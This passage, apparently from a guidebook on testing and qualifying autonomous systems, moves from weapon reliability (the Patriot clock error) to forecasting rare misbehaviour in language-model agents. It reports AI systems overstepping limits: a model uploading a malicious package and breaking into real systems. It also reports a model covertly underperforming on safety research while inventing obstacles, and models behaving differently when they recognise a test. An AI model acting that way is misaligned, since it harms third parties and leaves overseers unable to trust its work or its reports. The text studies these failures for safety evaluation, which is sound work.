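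The navy should therefore forecast a separate result for each tactic the enemy could plausibly adopt, and plan for the worst result. It could suspend automatic firing when the boats it meets suddenly change, even if nothing has gone wrong yet. Planning for the worst result can still be too cautious, since some tactics are difficult or expensive for the enemy, such as a good disguise that might cost more than the boat.

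### A rushed change in the Gulf War

Militaries have a strong reason to update weapons quickly when an enemy adapts, but a rushed update can be dangerous. The Patriot air-defence system in the 1991 Gulf War is a well-documented case. Engineers had designed it mainly to shoot down aircraft, and modified its software several times to deal with Iraq's much faster Scud missiles.

The Patriot's clock counted tenths of a second. The computer couldn't store one tenth exactly, so converting the count to seconds introduced an error of about 0.000000095 seconds per tick. After 100 hours, or 3.6 million ticks, the total was

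3,600,000 × 0.000000095 ≈ 0.34 seconds

A Scud travels more than half a kilometre in that time. The mathematician Robert Skeel explained in *SIAM News* in 1992 that the error had been harmless while it affected every time measurement equally, because it cancelled out when the computer subtracted one time from another. One of the modifications added a more accurate conversion, but the programmers didn't insert it everywhere it was needed. The computer then subtracted an inaccurate time from an accurate one, so the error no longer cancelled out.

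On 25 February 1991, a Patriot battery at Dhahran in Saudi Arabia had been running for over 100 hours when it failed to track an incoming Scud. The missile hit a barracks and killed 28 American soldiers. The US General Accounting Office, which investigated for Congress, reported in 1992 that the Army had learned of the problem from Israeli data two weeks before the attack. The data showed that after eight hours of running, the area where the radar looked for its target had shifted by 20 percent. The Army estimated that the system would lose its target after about 20 hours.

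An eight-hour test would therefore have ended in a successful interception. The Army assumed that nobody ran the system much longer than that, because it had planned to move the batteries often. It warned crews about "very long run times" without saying how long was too long. It began sending out corrected software on 16 February, but the software did not reach Dhahran until the 26th, a day after the attack.

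Regular restarts would have prevented the error from building up. A forecast that included the longest running time tested would have shown the crews that they had exceeded it. The Patriot's software was far simpler than a modern learned system, and the engineers could trace the fault to a few lines of code. If the fault had come from a rushed retraining of a neural network, they might have had no comparable lines to correct.

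### Whether limits make the effects foreseeable

Some critics conclude that commanders can't foresee the effects of autonomous weapons well enough to use them lawfully. Human Rights Watch argued in 2012 that weighing civilian harm against military advantage depends on context, and that nobody could program a machine in advance for every situation it might face. This argument is stronger when the enemy adapts, because the enemy may deliberately choose situations in which nobody has tested the weapon.

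The opposing argument is that a commander doesn't need to predict each decision if the mission limits the harm that any decision could cause. In the invented harbour, the navy could close a channel to civilian boats and let the system fire there for two hours at night. Suppose two fishing boats a night ignore the closure. At an error rate of one in 1,000, the expected number of boats hit by mistake is 0.002 per night. If the true error rate is ten times higher, the expected number is 0.02, and even if the system fires at everything, it hits two fishing boats a night.

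That ceiling holds for any software version and however the enemy disguises its boats, provided the weapon stays within its limits, which a run-time monitor could help to enforce, and the navy knows how many civilians are there. If families start fleeing the city by boat at night, the ceiling could rise from two boats to forty within hours. So the limits work only while somebody keeps checking who is in the area, which favours short missions.

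Someone must also be able to stop the weapon, because a commander who can't reach it can't carry out the duty to suspend an attack. The French committee suggests a permanent communication link, a recall command and, where appropriate, self-destruction if the link fails. Failure is a risk because an enemy has good reason to jam the link.

How well users can foresee a weapon's effects depends as much on the mission as on the weapon. A ship's gun that shoots down incoming missiles over open sea for ten minutes has few ways to harm civilians. A drone that searches a city for military vehicles for two days has many, and no test record is likely to cover them all. In 2021, the Red Cross recommended banning autonomous weapons that target people and those whose effects users can't sufficiently understand, predict and explain. For other autonomous weapons, it recommended limits on the types of target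 and the area, duration and scale of use.

States have not agreed on binding rules specifically for autonomous weapons. In December 2024, the UN General Assembly voted 166 to 3 for more consultations on these weapons, with Russia, Belarus and North Korea against. The main talks take place in Geneva, where a group of government experts had until 2026 to draft elements of a possible agreement and was due to report to a review conference that November. The group works by consensus, so a single state can block an agreement.

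A non-binding declaration from 2023 comes closest to lifelong qualification. It calls for rigorous testing of military AI throughout its life, and for monitoring of systems that keep learning or updating, so that critical safety features don't degrade. According to the guidebook, 58 countries have endorsed it, including the United States, Britain and France, but not Russia, China or India.

Definitions are another obstacle. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, observes that there is no agreed definition of "autonomous weapons". The Pentagon's definition covers any weapon that can select and engage targets without further human intervention, while the French committee's definition of a fully autonomous weapon requires that it can also change its own rules. The invented harbour system would be an autonomous weapon under the Pentagon's definition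 but only a partly autonomous one under the French committee's, so a treaty banning "fully autonomous weapons" might or might not apply to it.

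## General-purpose AI agents

A general-purpose AI agent is a language model, a program that writes text one fragment at a time, connected to tools such as a web browser, a mailbox or a command line. A user states a goal in ordinary words, and the agent chooses and carries out steps until it reaches the goal or stops without finishing. Like the harbour weapon, it is an autonomous system, but nobody can say in advance where it will operate or what it will be used for.

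Suppose the invented shuttle operator connects such an agent to its mailbox, booking records and refund account to answer passengers. Even if the operator limits the agent's tools, it can't easily limit what people ask the agent to do. Within a month, passengers are asking it to write to the council, translate a doctor's note and help with homework, and a staff member is using it to rewrite the timetable. The injury forecast for the shuttles relied on a table of scenarios and exposures, but a similar table for the agent would need new rows every day as users gave it new tasks.

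Each version is also in use for less time. OpenAI released four successive versions of GPT-5 between August 2025 and March 2026. An operator who waited for a year of service data would be assessing software that the supplier had already replaced several times.

Forecasters have one advantage over those in the car industry because they can give an agent the same input thousands of times. When a pedestrian steps out from behind a van, the event happens once and shows only whether the shuttle stopped that time. If an agent replies harmlessly to an email, testers can rerun the same email to measure the chance of a harmful reply, which may be one in 500.

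### Extrapolating from the worst queries in a test

In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) use this advantage to forecast behaviour that never occurred in testing. They start from the fact that test sets usually contain hundreds or thousands of queries, while models in service answer billions a day.

Suppose the operator worries that its agent will reveal one passenger's address to another. The operator tests the agent on 1,000 typical emails and sees no leak. By the rule of three, up to 3 in 1,000 emails could still cause a leak, or 300 of the 100,000 emails that arrive in a year. The method extracts more information from the same 1,000 emails in three steps.

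First, the tester estimates each query's elicitation probability, p, which is the chance that a reply to it shows the unwanted behaviour. The tester can sample many replies and count how many show it. If the tester is looking for one particular sentence, a second method takes much less computation. A language model assigns a probability to every possible next fragment of text, so the tester can multiply the probabilities of the sentence's successive fragments. This can measure a one in a million chance without sampling a million replies.

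The tester then converts each probability to a score:

ψ = −ln(−ln p)

A higher score means a more dangerous query. Extreme value theory, the statistics of maximums, implies that under fairly general conditions the highest scores follow one of three patterns. Jones and colleagues assume the Gumbel pattern, in which the logarithm of the share of queries above a score falls along a straight line:

ln(share of queries scoring above ψ) = aψ + b

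Here a is negative. The tester finds a and b by fitting the line to only the ten highest scores in the test.

In the last step, the tester extends the line. The worst of n queries should score about as high as the level that only one query in n exceeds. Setting the share to 1/n and solving gives

ψ = −(ln n + b) / a

and the tester converts this score back to a probability.

The effect is easier to see in powers of ten. If p is 10 to the power −k, each tenfold increase in the number of queries multiplies k by the same factor. Suppose the operator's test puts the worst email in 100 at one in a million (k = 6) and the worst in 1,000 at one in 10,000 (k = 4). The factor is two-thirds, and the forecast is:

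| Emails | k | Chance of a leak from the worst email |
|---|---|---|
| 100 (measured) | 6 | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| 1,000 (measured) | 4 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 10,000 (forecast) | 2.7 | 1 in 460 |
| 100,000 (forecast) | 1.8 | 1 in 60 |

Each of the 100,000 emails is unlikely to cause a leak, but together they create about a one in eight chance of at least one leak during the year. Jones and colleagues call this the aggregate risk.

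The example uses two points for simplicity, and its forecast is very sensitive to the measured values. If the operator had measured a probability of one in 5,000 for the worst email in 1,000, the forecast for 100,000 emails would be one in 25. If the measurement had been one in 20,000, the forecast would be one in 160. Fitting ten points reduces this sensitivity but doesn't remove it.

### How accurate the extrapolation is

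For their main test, Jones and colleagues generated queries asking for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They used test sets of 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast the risk of the worst query among as many as 90,000. When they used 900 queries to forecast for 90,000, 86 percent of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across all settings for worst-query risk, 72 percent were.

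The average error was 1.7 powers of ten, or a factor of about 50. That is much larger than those percentages suggest, so some of the misses must have been very large, though many of them involved probabilities too small for the error to matter much in practice. A simpler method, which fits a curve to all the scores instead of the highest ten, had an average error of 2.4 powers of ten. It also underestimated the risk 72 percent of the time, compared with 34 percent for the Gumbel method. For a safety forecast, this difference probably matters more than the difference in average error.

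They also tried the method on misaligned actions, which serve something other than what the developer intended. They wrote 100,000 sets of instructions giving a model roles such as sales assistant or medical adviser, and asked it multiple-choice questions about gaining power or avoiding shutdown. The forecast of the highest probability of a bad answer was off by 0.05 on average, against 0.12 for the simpler method. But the errors were 0.14 and 0.18 respectively when no test instruction had yet made the bad answer the more likely one, which is when a developer needs a forecast. Choosing an answer about avoiding shutdown is also very different from avoiding shutdown with real tools.

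The method assumes that queries in service come from the same mix as queries in the test. Jones and colleagues did not study changes in that mix, and they note that people trying to misuse a model may adapt to it. The ten highest scores must also already lie on the straight part of the line, which nobody can check from the test alone. The largest extrapolation they tested was about a thousandfold, whereas going from 1,000 queries to a billion is a millionfold extrapolation.

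*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) later tested parts of this. It used 309 harmful requests, each paraphrased 25 ways, and forecast the worst risk in 70 percent of the resulting queries from the other 30 percent. It found the forecasts reliable. This is a much easier test, because the second set was only a little over twice as large as the first, and paraphrases of the same request presumably ended up in both.

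*Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026) used a different method to estimate how often twelve models would consume extreme amounts of computing resources. The estimates varied substantially with the mix of prompts, so forecasts that assume the mix will stay the same may be unreliable. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) addresses how to score such estimates. By ordinary measures, forecasts of one in 100,000 and one in a billion both look almost perfect if the event doesn't happen, even though over a billion queries the first implies about 10,000 incidents and the second about one.

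*Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (2026) trains agents so that their worst cases are easier to extrapolate, which would help an assessor. But an agent that fails predictably may still fail often, so a developer would have to report both how predictable the failures are and how often they happen.

### Replaying past conversations with the next version

The assumption about the mix of queries is easier to defend if the queries come from real users. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, by Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, describes how OpenAI replays such queries. The shuttle operator's replay compared how two versions failed on the same recordings. OpenAI's replay also produces a forecast that the company can check after release.

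OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) describes a way to predict how a new version of ChatGPT will behave. Researchers take conversations from the current version, with identifying details removed, and cut each one off after a message from the user. The candidate version writes the next reply. Another model, following fixed instructions, then counts how many replies show each of 20 kinds of misbehaviour. After release, the same model counts them in real conversations. OpenAI announced in the June 2026 paper that it had started using the method in its safety reviews.

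These are some of the results for GPT-5.4, per 100,000 replies:

| Behaviour | Observed in GPT-5.2 | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | Observed in GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65 | 198 | 207 |
| Confirmation hacking | 45 | 23 | 18 |
| Hateful content | 18 | 25 | 39 |
| Fabricated facts | 268 | 127 | 322 |
| Calculator hacking | 11 | 1.7 | 35 |

In the first row, false statements about tools became three times as common, and the replay predicted this increase almost exactly. The last row covers "calculator hacking", in which an agent uses the web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had run a search. The forecast was for a large fall, but the rate tripled, so the forecast was off by a factor of 21.

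Over all 20 categories, the replay did no better than assuming that GPT-5.4 would behave like GPT-5.2. It was closer in 11 categories, but its average score was slightly worse. Williams and colleagues point out that many rates barely changed, which favours a forecast of no change. Rates rose by at least half or fell by at least a third in 11 categories, and the replay was closer in eight of those. But a developer can't know beforehand which rates will change that much, so the result for all 20 categories is fairer.

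The replay did better at predicting the direction of changes. Across three releases, it correctly predicted whether prohibited content would increase or decrease in 12 of the 13 cases where the change was large. OpenAI's usual set of deliberately difficult prompts gave the correct direction in seven.

Williams and colleagues traced the largest errors mainly to differences between the replay software and the software in service. They calculate that the largest error would have been about 2.5-fold if the replay had used a perfect copy of the service. They reached this explanation after seeing the results, so it is still a hypothesis, which can be tested on the next release. They had also revised the GPT-5.4 forecasts after the model's release, though before anyone on the team looked at the outcomes.

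Tools make replay harder. An agent that edits files and sends requests depends on the state of other computers, which has changed since the original conversation. Running an unreleased agent on live systems could cause the harm that the test is meant to predict. OpenAI instead had a second model simulate the tools' responses, using the original record, a copy of the code as it stood at the time and examples of past responses. A third model then tried to pick the real record out of each pair. It mistook the simulated record for the real one 12 percent of the time at first, and 49.5 percent of the time when the second model had all these aids, which is about the rate expected from guessing. This shows that the simulations look real to a model, but only rates observed after release can show whether they predict what agents do.

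Replay also can't find failures too rare to appear in the replayed conversations. Williams and colleagues note that a catastrophic failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations will probably not show up in a replay of one million. Replay and tail extrapolation could work together here, since replayed conversations provide the kind of realistic test set that extrapolation requires.

### When a test looks like a test

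Unlike a self-driving car, a language model might perform better when it is being tested, because test questions differ from real ones and the model has learned from enormous amounts of text that includes both.

Williams and colleagues gave GPT-5.2 complete records of its own work and asked it to classify each as a test or real use. It classified between 98.9 and 100 percent of the records from conventional tests as tests, compared with 5.4 percent of real conversations and 5.1 percent of replayed ones. The signs of a test were often obvious, such as exam-style questions or a request to save the answer in a file called "solution.py".

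A model that can tell a test from real use may not act on the difference. In 27 percent of runs in tests for scheming, the model's written reasoning mentioned that its conduct might be under evaluation. It never did so in ordinary tests of coding and mathematics. But the mere possibility that a model behaves differently when it suspects a test weakens the evidence from testing. Suppose the operator's agent pays out a false refund claim in one case out of 100, but always checks the claim if the case looks like a test. Ten thousand obvious tests would show no errors. Reweighting the results can't correct this, just as it couldn't produce a failure rate for snow.

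The problem seems to be growing. Transformer, a news site about AI, reported in September 2026 that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra mentioned being tested much more often than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Apollo Research, an outside evaluator with early access, concluded that this made its results less informative. Replay avoids most of the clues that reveal a test, so it is probably the best available remedy when testing common behaviour. It helps less with dangerous situations that real users have never created.

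### Real systems taken for a simulation

A model can also make the opposite mistake. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, September 2026) examines four cases. Claude models were doing security exercises in which they had to break into a fictional company's computers and retrieve hidden data. The instructions said there was no internet access, but somebody had misconfigured the exercises so that there was, and the models entered real organisations' systems.

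In the most serious case, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to the public library from which most Python programmers install software. Fifteen systems installed it, and the model used credentials from one of them to enter a security company's database. The model repeatedly wrote in its reasoning that its environment was simulated.

In July, Anthropic described the incidents as closer to operational failures, because the models appeared to believe that their targets were part of the exercise. It withdrew that account in September. When its researchers reran Mythos 5 from points in the record with stronger hints that the internet was real, the model mostly carried on and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic now attributes the incidents to reckless pursuit of the task and biased reading of the evidence. It says it should not have made such strong claims based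 only on what the model wrote about itself. Investigators of other agents should not rely only on an agent's explanation either, because it is another output of the system they are investigating.

Anthropic had not predicted any of this from its checks before release. Those checks had never included a security exercise that had no permitted solution and gave mixed signals about whether it was real, although each of these elements was familiar on its own.

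The misconfiguration isn't a complete explanation either. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) covers tests in which the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, had deliberately switched on internet access. In nine of 43 runs, Mythos 5 went beyond the intended scope of the exercise in ways that affected real people and organisations.

Anthropic then built simulated versions of the situation and tested newer models in them. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in 82 percent of runs, Claude Opus 5 in 31 percent and Claude Mythos 5.1 in 33 percent. These rates don't predict how often the models would cause harm in ordinary use, because the automated tester was trying to provoke bad behaviour and Anthropic doesn't know how often such situations arise in service. The newer models also acted harmfully only when they described their surroundings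 as fake, which was correct in these tests.

The comparison between versions is more useful, but its results are mixed. Anthropic also gave several models the original records, cut off just before a harmful step. With most records, the newer models avoided that step more often than the older ones. With one record, Opus 5 almost never avoided it, while the older Opus 4.6 did about 85 percent of the time.

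Anthropic trained two candidate versions of Mythos 5, only one of which was trained on tasks that reward giving up when there is no legitimate way forward. The version trained without those tasks did slightly worse on alignment tests, but the difference was within the usual variation between training runs, and employees found that version much more usable. Anthropic released it and now thinks that leaving out the tasks was a mistake. The company was right to compare the versions before release, but the real loss of safety was too small in its tests to distinguish from that variation.

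### A gap that appeared with a new version

OpenAI also had an incident in 2026, involving the AI company Hugging Face, and based a test on it. The test gives a model a difficult or impossible task and checks whether the model goes beyond the target it has permission to attack. According to OpenAI's launch announcement for GPT-6 Astra, GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48 percent of the time without its production safeguards, and Astra never did.

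In November 2026, OpenAI published another comparison of the same two models, *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks*. Staff had noticed Astra abandoning solutions that worked and inventing obstacles. Researchers then prepared matched coding tasks that presented the same work either as safety research or as research to make models more capable. Astra completed about 10 percent of the graded items in the safety version and about 16 percent in the capabilities version, and it didn't disclose that it was doing worse work. GPT-5.6 Sol had essentially no such gap.

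The model tended to score lower when its reasoning showed ethical doubts, which arose because some tasks involved work such as teaching a model to evade oversight. OpenAI thinks openly refusing would arguably have been right in many of those cases. The gap grew during reinforcement learning, but OpenAI did not find the exact cause, and its monitoring mostly missed the behaviour.

The reports describe an update that apparently removed one serious fault and added another. Nobody could have predicted the new fault from experience with GPT-5.6 Sol, because Sol didn't have it. An average score across all coding tasks could also have hidden it, just as a lower total of failures hid the 30 new ones in the shuttles' version 1.1. OpenAI found the fault because people noticed odd behaviour in use and then built a test in which only the stated purpose changed.

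Astra's result on the first test is also hard to interpret. A model that recognises tests more often than its predecessor could score zero because it is safer or because it recognised this test. This problem affects the coding comparison less, since a model that behaves better when it recognises a test would be unlikely to do worse on the safety tasks.

The finding also matters for qualification because AI agents now do a growing share of the testing and monitoring of other AI agents. A developer that relies on an agent to look for faults should plant a few known ones and count how many the agent reports.

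### Outsiders checking a developer's forecast

Most of the evidence in this field comes from the companies that sell the models. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, is the most elaborate example of a company's own forecast. Its section on misalignment is built like a safety case, with eight main claims, including that the models are unlikely to have strong hidden capabilities and that severe undetected misalignment is very unlikely. It then lists limitations, including that models may recognise tests more often than Anthropic believes, and concludes that the risk of catastrophic harm is "low". *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary for security specialists, notes that the previous report rated this risk "very low".

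Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) wrote *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* for METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems. Their best guess was that the section's risk rating is correct, but more because the models were not yet capable enough to cause a catastrophe than because of safeguards or training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that its methods would have detected a higher risk. After seeing examples that Anthropic withheld from the public version, they also thought the company's monitoring was weaker than the published evidence suggested.

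If a reviewer agrees with a rating but not with the argument for it, the rating won't hold for long. If the models are safe because they can't do much damage, each more capable version weakens that reason. The rating then has to be justified again with the evidence that METR found inadequate.

METR acknowledges that the review was fairly brief and relied on Anthropic's internal version of the report, with no independent access to the models' records. It also acknowledges that Anthropic could have vetoed publication or removed passages. Anthropic did neither, and its feedback led only to minor changes in wording and method.

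Reviewers have since had more access. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (November 2026) drew on extensive unpublished data about how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. METR again agreed that the risk of catastrophe had been low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. Five days later, Anthropic said in a securities filing that it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated progress, citing what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress rather than what it had observed from current models. Anthropic has also given METR wide access to investigate the security incidents.

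A rating of "low" is difficult to check afterwards, because a year without a catastrophe is the usual result of both low and moderate risk. Outsiders can more easily check forecasts of common misbehaviour, sometimes without the company's private data. When Williams and colleagues repeated their replay with 100,000 conversations from WildChat, a public collection from 2023 and 2024, the average error rose from a factor of 1.75 to 2.44. Individual predictions can be much less accurate. OpenAI reports on its alignment blog that 95 percent of WildChat predictions fell within about a factor of 11 of the real rate. That is accurate enough to tell a common fault from a rare one, but not to verify a claim that the latest version is 20 percent better.

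### The EU code of practice

The European Union has made some of this a continuing duty. Developers can voluntarily follow its General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, to show that they comply with the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models. These rules are separate from the Act's rules on changes to high-risk systems. The code's safety and security chapter covers only models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes of any model trained with more than 10²⁵ calculations.

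Developers that sign this chapter take on duties for the whole life of a model:

| When | What the developer must do |
|---|---|
| During development | Run lighter evaluations at trigger points set in advance, such as an amount of training computation |
| By release | Complete a full risk assessment and send the EU's AI Office a report explaining why the risk is acceptable |
| In service | Monitor the model and give independent evaluators access to it |
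| When a change or new evidence undermines the explanation | Update the report, and do so before release if the change is deliberate |
| At least every six months | Update the report on its most capable models, with some exceptions |
| At least every year | Review its own safety framework |
| After a serious incident | Send a first report within 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |

The code gives unusual attention to the problems of testing agents. Giving a model a new tool or more computing time per answer can count as a change, even if the model's parameters stay the same. Evaluators must try to minimise the risk that a model deceives them during a test. Developers must also estimate when they will have a model that exceeds the highest level of risk reached so far, and the AI Office can later compare this forecast with events.

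But the code lets each developer define its own risk levels and decide which are acceptable. It sets no minimum accuracy for forecasts and doesn't require anyone to publish rates like those in the GPT-5.4 table.

The deadlines for reporting incidents also start when the developer learns that its model was involved. One of the four break-ins that Anthropic described took place in January 2026. Its first search, of about 141,000 records, missed this break-in, and the company found it only in August, while collecting records to send to METR. Anthropic then searched 481 million records. A deadline of a few days does little good if the developer takes seven months to notice the incident, so a regulator should also ask how thoroughly each developer looks for incidents.
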